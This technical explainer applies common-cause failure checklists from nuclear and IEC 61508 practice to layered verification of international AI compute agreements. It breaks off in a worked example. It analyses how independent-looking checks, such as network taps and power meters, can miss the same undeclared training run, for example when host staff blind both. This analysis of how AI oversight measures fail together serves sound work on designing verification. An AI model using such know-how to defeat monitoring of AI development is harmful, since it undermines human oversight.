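# Partial beta-factor checklists: scoring the dependence between verification layers without failure data

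## Why layers that look independent can fail together, and what the beta factor measures

A partial beta-factor checklist is a scoring form for estimating, without failure records, how often the redundant parts of a safety system will fail together. The two best-known checklists belong to the Unified Partial Method, the usual approach in the UK nuclear industry, and to Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Both deal with common-cause failure, in which two or more redundant parts fail at or near the same time from one shared cause. Zio (2025), in a lecture on dependent failures, warned that analysts who leave such failures out will grossly underestimate risk, because a shared cause defeats the redundancy.

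Verifying an international agreement on AI computing would raise the same problem. Suppose inspectors have two ways of checking a data centre. Network taps sample the data passing between the chips, and power meters record how much electricity the chips draw. If the operator trains an undeclared model, each method alone would miss it one time in ten. Both would miss it one time in a hundred if their failures were independent, but could miss it as often as one time in ten if their failures were linked.

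### What a verification layer is

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four subgoals. The verifier must confirm that the host (the state or company whose data centres are under inspection) has accurately described how it uses its chips, that this use obeys the rules, that the declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters of chips exist. A verification layer is a set of similar mechanisms, one for each subgoal, that could check compliance from end to end by itself. A power meter alone is not a layer, but it becomes part of one when the verifier also re-runs samples of the declared work on trusted chips, tests the declared models, and tracks chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

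Baker and colleagues propose six verification layers: security features built into AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They call these "largely independent" and expect stacking them to provide substantial redundancy, but warn that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been stress-tested. If six wholly independent layers each missed one violation in ten, all six would miss the same violation one time in a million. Even a small amount of dependence makes a joint miss far more likely, as the arithmetic below shows.

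### Root causes, coupling factors and defences

Suppose a tank has two level transmitters, so that one can raise the alarm if the other fails. If a technician makes the same calibration mistake on both, both will read low and neither will raise the alarm when the tank overfills. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) uses a similar example to distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor. The root cause is why a part fails, here the calibration error. The coupling factor is what the parts have in common that lets the same cause reach them all, here the technician and the procedure. A coupling factor doesn't cause failures by itself, since a careful technician can calibrate every transmitter on the site without harm.

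Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, treat anything shared as a possible coupling factor, including design, hardware, software, staff, procedures, environment and location. Analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, start similarly, by grouping components that resemble each other in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

A defence is a measure that removes a root cause, such as by training the technician, or a coupling factor, such as by having a different technician calibrate each transmitter. Rausand and Lundteigen note that a defence against root causes reduces single failures as well as joint ones, so it may not change the proportion of failures that are joint. Weakening the coupling lowers that proportion, and is sometimes the only option, since operators cannot prevent snow or sea spray. Hauge and colleagues caution that under diversity, the practice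 of using different kinds of device for the same job, technicians who look after many kinds know each one less well and may make more mistakes.

Rausand and Lundteigen remark that after almost five decades of analysis the field has no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure. Most authors exclude cascading failures, in which one part breaks and the extra load then breaks its neighbours. Zio gives the 2003 blackout in the north-east of the United States as an example of a cascade, and the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of a common cause. Hauge and colleagues counted failures as joint only if they came to light in the same test, or at the same time in operation. In verification, the counterpart of a component failure is a missed detection, in which a layer fails to reveal a violation that has taken place. It is natural to say that two layers fail together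 when both miss the same violation.

### The beta factor

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen consider it perhaps the most commonly used model of common-cause failure across industries. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a part's failures whose cause also makes its redundant partner fail. A β of 0.05 means that one failure in twenty has such a shared cause.

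To carry the model over to two verification layers, let q be the probability that a layer misses a given violation, and let it be the same for both. Of that probability, βq comes from shared causes and (1−β)q from causes peculiar to the layer. Both layers miss the violation if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for reasons of its own. The probability of the second route is (1−β)q multiplied by itself, which gives

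P(both miss) ≈ βq + ((1−β)q)²

The formula is approximate because it ignores the small chance that both routes occur at once. With q = 0.1 it gives these values:

| β | Shared causes, βq | Separate causes, ((1−β)q)² | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0090 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.0500 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |

A β of 0.05 makes a joint miss 40 percent more likely than it would be if the layers were independent, and a β of 0.5 makes it more than five times as likely. If one layer has missed a violation, the chance that the other missed it too is 10 percent at β = 0, 14 percent at β = 0.05 and 52.5 percent at β = 0.5.

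Shared failures matter more as the individual layers improve. If two layers each miss one violation in a hundred, the probability that both miss the same violation is 0.0001 if they are independent, but about 0.0006, nearly six times as high, if β is 0.05. The shared term shrinks in proportion to q, while the separate term shrinks in proportion to q², so as engineers improve each layer separately, shared failures soon make up almost all the remaining risk.

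Extra layers do not help much either, at least in this model. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a pair of channels with a group of three that works by majority vote, and the shared term is the same for both because the model assumes that a common cause disables every channel. Six layers with q = 0.1 and a β of 0.05 would thus all miss the same violation about one time in 200, compared with one in a million for independent layers. The one-in-200 figure is pessimistic. Hauge and colleagues note that real events often disable only two or three parts out of four, and the Norwegian PDS method they use corrects for this with factors that depend on the size and voting of the group.

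For equipment that breaks silently and waits for a periodic test, engineers write the same formula with time in it. If λ is the rate of dangerous failures that no alarm reveals, and τ the interval between tests, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that both of two channels are out of action as

[(1−β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The factor of one half arises because a failure at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the test interval. The factor of one third is slightly larger than the quarter that squaring one half would give, because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the interval, just before their common test. A shared test date is therefore a mild form of dependence that β does not include.

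Because β is a fraction, it can rise while a system improves. If 10 of a layer's 100 misses have shared causes, β is 0.10. If engineers then eliminate half of the other 90, the layer is better, but β rises to 10/55, or 0.18. The model also assumes that the parts are alike. For unlike channels, Rausand and Lundteigen describe the practice of using the geometric mean of the failure rates, and warn that it can give unrealistic results when the rates are far apart. If one layer misses 1 percent of violations and another misses 20 percent, the geometric mean is about 4.5 percent, and with β = 0.5 the shared term alone is 2.2 percent. But the two layers cannot jointly miss more than the 1 percent that the better one misses by itself.

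β also describes dependence in one direction only. Baker and colleagues argue that staff-based layers strengthen the technical ones, since a state that tampers with chips must involve people who may talk. If so, a host that defeats the chips' security features has given the whistleblower programme more chances to catch it, and a joint miss could be rarer than independence implies. Rausand and Lundteigen call this negative dependence. No β between 0 and 1 can express it, because the formula never gives less than q² at β = 0 and rises from there for layers of any useful quality.

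### Counting failures, and having none to count

Where failure records exist, estimating beta starts with counting failures. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Among 346 level transmitters, they found 54 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed. Of these, 41 were single failures, and 13 belonged to three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters.

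Dividing the 13 by the 54 gives a β of 24 percent. This tends to be an overestimate, because the transmitters that failed together did not necessarily back each other up. Counting each event as a failure of two transmitters gives 6/(41+6), or 13 percent, which tends to be an underestimate because it counts the nine failures in the largest event as two. A third estimate, from the PDS method, is the probability that another particular transmitter in the group has failed, given that one has. The group sizes were not on record, so Hauge and colleagues assumed groups of nine, the size of the largest event, and obtained 18 percent.

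The same 54 failures therefore support any value from 13 to 24 percent, depending on the estimator. The estimates are also sensitive to a single event, in which the nine transmitters failed together because someone had chosen the wrong measuring principle for the application. Without those nine failures, simple division would give 4/45, or 9 percent.

Data as good as this are rare. Safety equipment seldom fails, joint failures are rarer still, and Hauge and colleagues found that many multiple failures were never recorded as common-cause events. Nuclear engineers have done the most to address the shortage. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database for US commercial plants, and staff classify and code each event before it is used to estimate parameters.

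A verification regime that nobody has built has no such records, and running one would not necessarily produce them. The next test reveals a broken transmitter, but a violation that every layer misses goes unrecorded unless a defector or a later investigation exposes it. Those missing records are the ones needed to estimate β. Violations staged with the host's consent could supply counts, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which friendly attackers try to defeat a system. But a useful estimate would take a discouraging number of staged violations. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a thousand would produce about 14 joint misses. About nine of those would be coincidences, and the analysts would have to work out which.

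A partial beta-factor checklist uses graded judgements in place of the missing failure counts. The analyst rates the system under headings, or sub-factors, such as separation, diversity, staff training and control of the environment. Experts have set the score for each answer in advance, and the analyst adds up the scores and converts the total into β.

### Known shared parts and the unknown remainder

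Some dependence needs no β because the analyst can see its source. Hauge and colleagues describe an installation where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire event. This looked like a typical common-cause failure until investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves. The unit had just been overhauled, which had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues would ideally model such a shared component as a separate source of failure.

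Analysts do so with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In one of Rausand and Lundteigen's examples, the unwanted event is that two pressure sensors fail to detect high pressure. The branches include independent failure of both sensors, a plugged pipe connection that serves both, and miscalibration of both. When the analyst lacks the data to separate the shared causes, a single box marked "common cause" covers them, and β is used to quantify it.

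The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) tells analysts to include specific mechanisms in the fault tree whenever they can, and to keep common-cause events for the dependencies they have not included. In the risk study for the Surry nuclear plant in the United States, for example, analysts added a separate term for steam that could disable all three pump trains of a backup water supply, two driven by motors and one by a turbine. The IAEA guide generally treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, but asks for care where diverse components contain identical parts. This exception matters for verification layers, because layers as different as a chip and a power meter may still depend on the same signing key or the same declaration (the host's own statement of its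 chips, sites and workloads).

The value of β therefore depends on the tree it belongs to. The more shared causes an analyst draws in the tree, the fewer β has to cover, so a value borrowed from another study may include causes that the new tree already shows. Suppose each of two layers misses a violation with probability 0.1, of which 0.02 comes from one known shared part and 0.08 from everything else. With a β of 0.05 for the remainder, the probability that both layers miss is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.08 + (0.95 × 0.08)², or about 0.030. An analyst who overlooks the shared part and applies the same β to the whole 0.1 gets 0.014, less than half as much. An analyst who includes the shared part but forgets to subtract it from the 0.1 counts it twice and gets 0.034.

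## The Unified Partial Method's tables, worked through

Engineers use the Unified Partial Method (UPM) to choose β for the shared causes that they have not drawn in the fault tree. They grade a system under eight sub-factors, look up a score for each grade, add the scores and divide the total by 50,000. Deciding what belongs to the system and which grades to give it takes much longer than the arithmetic.

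### From Rolls-Royce to the gas-cooled reactors

In 1986 Rolls-Royce and Associates, a British company that designed naval reactors, produced a checklist for standard systems. Zitrou (2006), in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, describes it as a refinement of earlier partial beta-factor models, with the number of sub-factors cut to eight. Four concerned design (separation, similarity, complexity and analysis), two concerned operation (procedures and training), and two concerned the environment (control and tests). Rolls-Royce and Associates added the partial betas, whereas some other models of the time multiplied them. Adding them has a practical advantage, because the largest number on the form identifies the largest contributor to β. Zitrou objects to the addition because she thinks it misrepresents how the defences work together.

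Humphreys published a similar method in 1987, which Hauge and colleagues call one of the first attempts to fit β to a particular application. Like UPM, it has eight factors under design, operation and environment, weighted by expert judgement. Hauge and colleagues report that it gives values of β between 0.01 and 30 percent. UPM has practically the same upper limit, but its lowest value is about 0.1 percent, ten times higher than Humphreys's.

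Brand and Gabbot, working for AEA Technology in the UK, extended the Rolls-Royce checklist in 1993. They combined it with the cut-off method, an older way of judging a whole system at once, so analysts could use one procedure for both. Brand followed with a workbook in 1996. The eight sub-factors are recognisably those of 1986, although four have new names: similarity became redundancy and diversity, complexity became understanding, procedures became operator interaction, and training became safety culture.

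UPM then became the usual method in the UK nuclear industry, but analysts elsewhere seldom use it. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, call it the normal approach for the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactors, a British design. These reactors are few and have many components found in no other type, so international failure databases are of limited help. UPM needs no failure records, and an analyst who understands the system can apply it without being an expert.

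EDF Energy, which operates the reactors, has looked for a replacement. It commissioned a study of alpha factors, the proportions of failure events that involve one component, two components, three components and so on. Analysts estimate these from operating experience. By 2014 the study had been running for two years. In preliminary results from the gas-cooled reactors' records, the alpha factors for three or more components were all zero. The zeros reflect how short the records are, and three components could still fail together. Rowlands and El-Shanawany were therefore investigating generic American values, which they could then update with whatever British data existed.

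### Choosing between β and a cut-off

The analyst first draws a boundary around the equipment under assessment, then fills in a pre-analysis table recording what data are available and how much time the analysis can take. On that basis, the analyst chooses whether to estimate β for a group of components or a cut-off for the whole system.

A cut-off directly estimates the probability that the whole system fails when called on. The method dates from 1981, when Bourne and colleagues assumed that common-cause failures limit how reliable any type of design can be, and listed a limiting failure probability for each basic type. Redundancy, diversity and fail-safe design counted in a system's favour, while complexity, difficulty of testing and the need for human action counted against it. The estimate does not separate failures with a shared cause from those that coincide by chance, because the method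 assumes that shared causes dominate.

In UPM, the analyst assigns the same categories under the same eight sub-factors whichever option is used, and only the scores and the divisor differ. Zitrou gives a cut-off range of one failure in a hundred demands to one in a million. This ten-thousandfold range spans four steps from the worst category to the best, so improving every sub-factor by one category lowers the cut-off by a factor of ten on average.

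The two options need different inputs. β is a fraction, which the analyst must multiply by a failure probability from another source. If a pump fails to start one time in a hundred and β is 0.05, shared causes disable both pumps of a pair about one time in 2,000. A cut-off needs no failure probability for the single pump, so using one for verification layers would avoid having to estimate how often one layer would miss a violation, which nobody knows. But the scores express what engineers thought plausible for the safety systems of a nuclear plant, and nothing ties them to the performance of inspectors or chips. Zitrou also reports that Ansell and Phillips criticised the cut-off method, arguing that its developers meant it as a rough indication and never as an estimator of reliability.

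### The eight sub-factors

For each sub-factor, the analyst uses a table of criteria to choose the category that best describes the system, from A (worst) to E (best). The redundancy and diversity sub-factor has two more categories, A+ (between A and B) and B+ (between B and C).

**Redundancy and diversity** concerns how many spare components the system has and how different they are from one another. Category A covers simple redundancy, such as two identical components of which only one is needed. Zitrou also assigns A to three identical components of which two must work. Both systems can lose only one component and still work. Systems with more spare capacity, or with different kinds of equipment doing the same job, get better categories.

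The beta-factor model gives no credit for extra parts against a common cause, but operating experience shows that they help. Zitrou explains that UPM includes redundancy as a sub-factor to correct for this. A β from UPM therefore already includes some credit for group size, and an analyst who also applied the group-size factors of the Norwegian PDS method would count that credit twice.

**Separation** concerns the distance and barriers between redundant parts. A fire can burn two pumps that sit side by side in one room, but it probably won't burn two in different buildings. Separation is the easiest of the eight to judge from a drawing or a walk around the plant.

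**Understanding** covers how well designers, operators and analysts know the system. It depends on the system's complexity and people's experience with it, so a novel system scores badly even if its designers are excellent. **Analysis** covers the safety studies engineers have already done. Category A means nobody has done a formal safety assessment and the designers knew nothing about dependent failures.

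**Operator interaction** covers how much the staff handle the system and how good their written procedures are. The technician's calibration error in the earlier tank example would fall here. People can make the same mistake on each redundant part even when the parts are far apart, and this sub-factor has the largest scores in the table.

The score for **safety culture** depends largely on training. Category D, the second best, requires simulator training in normal operation, dedicated staff, and evidence of a good safety culture that includes systematic training for emergencies. This standard is already demanding, and the evidence of a good culture is hard to verify because it leaves more room for opinion than a count of simulator hours.

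**Environmental control** covers what can reach the equipment, such as heat, damp, dust and unauthorized people. **Environmental testing** is about which conditions the equipment can withstand, and whether anyone tested it under them before relying on it.

Only two of the defences, separation and redundancy/diversity, deal mainly with coupling factors. Several of the others, such as safety culture, work at least partly by removing root causes. Removing root causes may leave the proportion of joint failures unchanged, yet in UPM a better grade always lowers β. An analyst can reasonably argue for the reduction where a defence prevents shared failures in particular, but the reduction doesn't follow from the definition of β.

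### The scores

The table below lists Brand's scores for β, as reproduced in Lindberg's later evaluation of the method. The last two rows show each column's total and that total divided by 50,000, which is the β of a system that falls into the same category for every factor.

| Sub-factor | A | A+ | B | B+ | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 1750 | 875 | 425 | 213 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
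| Separation | 2400 | – | 580 | – | 140 | 35 | 8 |
| Understanding | 1750 | – | 425 | – | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Analysis | 1750 | – | 425 | – | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Operator interaction | 3000 | – | 720 | – | 175 | 40 | 10 |
| Safety culture | 1500 | – | 360 | – | 90 | 20 | 5 |
| Environmental control | 1750 | – | 425 | – | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Environmental testing | 1200 | – | 290 | – | 70 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 15,100 | – | 3,650 | – | 875 | 210 | 51 |
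| β | 0.302 | – | 0.073 | – | 0.0175 | 0.0042 | 0.00102 |

Among the sub-factors, operator interaction accounts for 20 percent of the worst possible total, separation for 16 percent and environmental testing for 8 percent. These shares hardly change from one column to the next, because the scores in every row fall at about the same rate.

Each full step, from A to B, B to C and so on, divides the score by about four, with some rounding. Zitrou traces this nearly geometric spacing to an assumption that each further improvement in a system's defences is harder to achieve than the last. The gain from an improvement therefore depends heavily on where the system starts. In operator interaction, moving from A to B removes 2,280 points, or 0.046 from β, while moving from D to E removes 30 points, or 0.0006.

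Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, recomputed the scores from Humphreys' original derivation. With their figures and a divisor of 51,000, a system in category A for every subfactor has a β of 0.3, compared with 0.302 from Brand's scores. The difference is probably due to rounding and is too small to matter in practice.

In the Rolls-Royce model, as Zitrou describes it, the developers chose the scores so that the highest and lowest possible values of β would agree with observations and with generally accepted values, so these limits are not a finding. The divisor of 50,000 only converts the totals into fractions within the chosen range and has no physical meaning.

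### A worked example

Zitrou applies the method to a system of three identical components, at least two of which must work. The assessor consults the criteria, assigns the categories and gives a reason for each choice.

| Sub-factor | Category | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 1750 | 68.5% |
| Separation | B | 580 | 22.7% |
| Understanding | D | 25 | 1.0% |
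| Analysis | D | 25 | 1.0% |
| Operator interaction | D | 40 | 1.6% |
| Safety culture | D | 20 | 0.8% |
| Environmental control | C | 100 | 3.9% |
| Environmental testing | D | 15 | 0.6% |

The scores add up to 2,555, and dividing by 50,000 gives a β of 0.051. The analyst then uses it like any other β. If each component fails one time in a thousand when called on, shared causes disable the system about five times in 100,000. Coincidental failures of two components disable it only about three times in a million, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, which is the part of the calculation that depends on the checklist.

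Redundancy and separation make up 91 percent of the total, and the system has good grades almost everywhere else. If the engineers introduced enough diversity to move the first sub-factor from A to B, β would fall from 0.051 to 0.025. Raising all five D grades to E, which might take years of work on training, procedures and testing, would lower β only to 0.049. If the scores are roughly right, the form is a useful guide here to where effort should go.

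The same figures show which disagreements between assessors matter. Assessors who disagree over a C or a D for safety culture will get 0.053 and 0.051, while those who disagree over an A or a B for redundancy will get 0.051 and 0.025. UPM gives no range around its result, so a reader who sees only "β = 0.051" cannot tell that one contestable grade accounts for half of it. Reporting the result with the doubtful grades moved up and down by one category would at least show this.

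### How high and how low β can go

No system can score below 0.00102 or above 0.302. The lower limit is a sensible precaution because it prevents an analyst from claiming complete independence based only on a form. The upper limit is more troublesome because it is too low for closely linked parts. If two parts fail together nine times in ten, β should be 0.9, but the worst possible grades give only 0.302.

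A single bad grade has even less effect. A system in category E for everything except operator interaction, where it is in category A, scores 3,041 points:

β = (3000 + 41)/50,000 = 0.061

This is the largest β that one A can produce on an otherwise perfect form. An A for separation alone gives 0.049, and an A for environmental testing alone gives 0.025. These values make sense if each sub-factor is one modest influence among many, but not if the bad grade stands for something that can defeat every redundant part by itself.

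Suppose that two verification layers each miss one violation in ten, and that the host's staff operate the instruments for both. An analyst who gave the layers an A for operator interaction and an E for everything else would get a β of 0.061 and a joint-miss probability of about 0.015. But if the staff could blind both layers whenever they could blind one, the layers would always fail together, and the true probability would be 0.1, nearly seven times as high. Even an A for all eight sub-factors would raise the estimate only to 0.035.

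The Norwegian level transmitters had a β of 13 to 24 percent, which is within UPM's range. But a system needs an A under at least two sub-factors to reach 13 percent, and under at least five to reach 24 percent. Most of the joint failures came from choosing the wrong measuring principle. An assessor who had foreseen that kind of problem would probably have marked down understanding or analysis, but an A for either one, with E for the rest, gives a β of only 3.6 percent. One bad decision in an otherwise well-run plant can thus produce more dependence than UPM would attribute to it, though the transmitters are only one sample.

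UPM also misses some distinctions that no choice of categories can express. Rowlands and El-Shanawany note that it ignores whether components run continuously or stand by until needed, and whether the probability of common-cause failure changes over time. It also accounts only partly for success criteria, meaning how many of the components must work. In Zitrou's usage, a pair of components of which one must work gets the same redundancy score as a trio of which two must work, although coincidental failures are three times as likely to defeat the trio. An analyst can account for this difference when calculating the system's failure probability, but β itself will be the same.

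### Shared services, human actions and software

Brand excluded three kinds of dependence from the method: shared service systems, dependence between human actions, and software.

A service system supplies something that the redundant parts need to work, such as electricity, cooling water or compressed air. If one switchboard feeds two pumps, its failure stops both, however well the pumps score. The switchboard therefore belongs in the fault tree as a separate source of failure, like the hydraulic unit that powered the emergency shutdown valves. If an analyst assigns a poor grade for separation instead, a few hundredths of β replace a definite failure probability.

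Human actions are dependent when one mistake makes the next more likely. An operator who has misread an alarm may then take a second wrong step, and a colleague who checks the work may accept the first reading. UPM accounts for people, through operator interaction and safety culture, but only as causes of equipment failing together. It does not cover a system of two people who are supposed to check each other. Interviews and whistleblower programmes, two of the verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose, involve this kind of dependence between people.

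Identical copies of a software program contain the same errors, so the same input can make them all fail at once, and separate rooms or good ventilation don't prevent this. Brand left such failures out. Yet the criteria for understanding put any system that contains software in category A, which adds 1,750 points. Even if every other grade is an E, β is then at least 1,795/50,000, or about 0.036.

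That score is a penalty for systems that people find hard to understand, not an estimate of how often shared software will fail. Two controllers get the same score whether they run one program or separate programs written by different teams in different languages. The redundancy and diversity grade can lower β for the second pair, but not below 0.036, and it cannot raise β close to 1 for the first pair. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, have since altered the method to deal with software itself. Under Brand's original scores, network taps, digital power meters and chips that sign statements about their own workload would all start from 1,750 points, whether or not they shared any code.

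## The IEC 61508 Part 6 tables, worked through

The IEC 61508 checklist covers programmable electronics in any industry. Engineers answer each question with yes or no instead of a grade, and every yes earns points. More points mean a lower β, the reverse of the Unified Partial Method (UPM). The total selects one of only four β values.

### What the standard covers

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as the sensors, computer and valves that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. The guidelines in Part 6, most recently revised in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), include Annex D, a method for estimating β for hardware-related common-cause failures. The method does not cover failures that occur because two computers run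 the same faulty program. The annex is informative, which means engineers may estimate β in some other way.

The estimate of β can decide whether a design is acceptable. The standard ranks safety functions by integrity level, and a function at level 3 must fail in fewer than one demand in 1,000. Suppose one channel (one complete set of redundant equipment) fails in one demand in 100. With a β of 10 percent, a pair of such channels fails in slightly more than one demand in 1,000, which is too often for level 3. If β is 5 percent, the pair fails in about six demands in 10,000 and meets the limit.

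The points and bands below come from the first edition, IEC (2000). Engineers working to the 2010 edition should use that edition's tables, because the revision changed at least the treatment of voting.

### The questions and their points

The 2000 edition has 39 questions in eight groups, which correspond closely to UPM's eight sub-factors. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 in the 2010 edition. The engineer estimates β separately for the sensors, the logic subsystem (the electronics that decide whether to act) and the final elements, such as valves. Logic has its own points, while sensors and final elements share a second set. These are some of the questions for logic, several of them shortened:

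| Group | Question | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Are the channels on separate circuit boards? | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Separation | Are the channels in separate cabinets? | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Diversity | Is one channel electronic and the other built from relays? | 7.0 | – |
| Diversity | Do different people maintain each channel at different times? | 2.5 | – |
| Competence | Have designers had training in common-cause failures? | 2.0 | 3.0 |
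| Competence | Have maintainers had training in common-cause failures? | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Environmental control | Is access for personnel limited, for example by locked cabinets? | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Environmental control | Are signal and power cables separate at all positions? | 2.0 | 1.0 |

X points are for the part of a measure's benefit that self-testing can increase, and Y points are for the rest. Most measures earn both. Modules that can be replaced on site, for example, earn X points because technicians can quickly remove a faulty channel after a self-test finds it. They earn Y points because the manufacturer then repairs the module under controlled conditions, where mistakes are less likely. Maintainer training earns mostly Y points, because a self-test does little to stop someone from making the same mistake twice.

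A question earns points only if the answer is a complete yes. If the signal and power cables run together for the last metre, the engineer gets no points for keeping them apart elsewhere. Some answers also need documents, such as records of the design reviews. Others concern how people will run a system that does not exist yet. For these, IEC tells designers to make reasonable assumptions and to inform the eventual user of the procedures they have assumed. Anyone scoring a planned verification regime would have to do the same, and the score would describe the regime only if the inspectors followed those procedures.

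Adding up the best answers that one logic subsystem could claim gives the weight of each group:

| Group | Highest X | Highest Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 16.5 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Complexity, design and experience | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Assessment and feedback | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Procedures | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Competence and training | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
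| Environmental control | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Environmental testing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20 |
| Total | 52.5 | 47.5 | 100 |

The points for sensors and final elements also add up to 100, with the same total for each group. These round numbers suggest that the committee first divided 100 points among the groups and then divided each group's points among its questions.

The weights differ sharply from UPM's. Environmental testing accounts for 20 percent of the points here, against 8 percent in UPM, and all 20 percent depend on one question about heat, vibration, humidity and electromagnetic interference. Procedures account for 10 percent, half the share of operator interaction in UPM. The two forms are for different equipment, and damp or interference may well threaten circuit boards more than pumps, but an engineer choosing whether to spend money on testing or procedures could reach opposite conclusions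 depending on the form used.

To discourage engineers from earning all their points in a few groups, IEC strongly recommends that each group supply at least one-twentieth of the total. A system with 80 points should have at least four in every group.

### Why frequent self-testing earns credit

A shared cause can disable channels at different times. If a cooling fan stops, heat may destroy one processor at noon and the other at three o'clock. A self-test that runs every minute would detect the first failure almost three hours before the second, so the system could shut the plant down safely in between.

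The engineer therefore calculates two scores. For dangerous failures that the self-tests cannot detect, the score is

S = X + Y

For dangerous failures that they can detect, the score is

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

Z depends on how often the tests run and on their diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that they detect. The permitted interval is much longer for sensors and final elements than for logic:

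| Coverage | Logic: under 1 min | Logic: 1–5 min | Logic: over 5 min | Sensors and final elements: under 2 h | 2 h–2 days | 2 days–1 week | Over 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% or more | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% or more | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The score S gives β for undetected failures, and S_D gives a second value, β_D, for detected ones. If λ_DU and λ_DD are the rates of undetected and detected dangerous failures in one channel, the rate of shared dangerous failures is

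λ_DU β + λ_DD β_D

The credit is justified only if someone or something acts on a detected fault before the remaining channels fail. IEC allows a Z above zero in three situations. In the first, the system shuts down automatically when it finds a fault. In the second, it keeps running, but the tests can locate the fault and the system can still make the plant safe after later faults. If neither applies, staff must follow a formal procedure to investigate the cause within the test interval, and must repair the channel in that time or shut the plant down if the cause could spread.

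These conditions rule out many claims. A chemical plant can seldom shut down within minutes of a single fault in its electronics, and unless it does, the logic gets no credit for self-testing. If software tests one module after another, the test interval is the time needed to test them all. IEC also warns about groups of three channels that act by majority vote. If staff leave one failed channel in place and a second then fails, the two faulty channels can outvote the good one.

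For verification layers, the equivalent of a shutdown would be an inspection or a halt to computing soon after one layer reports a fault. A chip that only logs a failed self-test would not qualify.

### From score to β

The engineer looks up each score in a table with four rows:

| S or S_D | β or β_D for logic | β or β_D for sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
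| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |

A score of exactly 70 appears in two rows. It presumably belongs to the higher band, since a score of exactly 120 counts in the highest band.

Since S cannot exceed 100, no system can reach the highest band without credit for self-testing. For undetected failures, β for a logic subsystem ranges from 1 percent with a perfect score to 5 percent if every answer is no. For sensors, the range is 2 to 10 percent. The form can therefore change this β only by a factor of five, whereas UPM's best and worst values differ by a factor of about 300.

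The upper limits are surprisingly low for systems with none of the listed precautions. IEC explains that they are lower than engineers would normally use because other parts of the standard already require measures against systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, manufacture or procedures. A β of 10 percent is therefore the worst case for sensors in a system that complies with the rest of IEC 61508. We can infer little from it about equipment designed without those rules, and even less about interviews or whistleblower programmes. Every main estimate of β in the field data that Hauge and colleagues collected for level transmitters was above 10 percent.

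If two verification layers each missed one violation in ten, the worst score for sensors would imply that both miss the same violation about 1.8 percent of the time. Layers that always fail together would both miss 10 percent, so this form, like UPM, cannot describe them.

The choice of column can matter as much as the answers. A sensor that contains programmable electronics counts as logic if it is in the same building as the main logic subsystem, and as a sensor if elsewhere. If a verifier scored digital power meters this way and they earned 60 points, their β would be 2 percent in the same building as the verifier's computer and 5 percent in another building.

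### A worked example

Suppose two identical electronic channels control a plant's emergency shutdown, and either can trigger it. The engineers answer yes to these questions:

| Group | Measures in place | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate circuit boards and cabinets | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Hardware self-tests that use the same technology as the channels; different maintainers at different times | 4.5 | 1.0 |
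| Complexity, design and experience | Proven techniques; over five years' experience with the hardware; no more than ten inputs or outputs per channel; protection against electrical surges | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Assessment and feedback | Failure analysis, with the shared causes it revealed designed out | 0 | 3.0 |
| Procedures | Staggered maintenance; circuit-board repairs at a qualified centre; diagnostic coverage above 99 percent | 4.5 | 3.0 |
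| Competence and training | Trained designers | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Environmental control | Limited access | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Environmental testing | Tests against all relevant conditions | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | | 30.0 | 28.0 |

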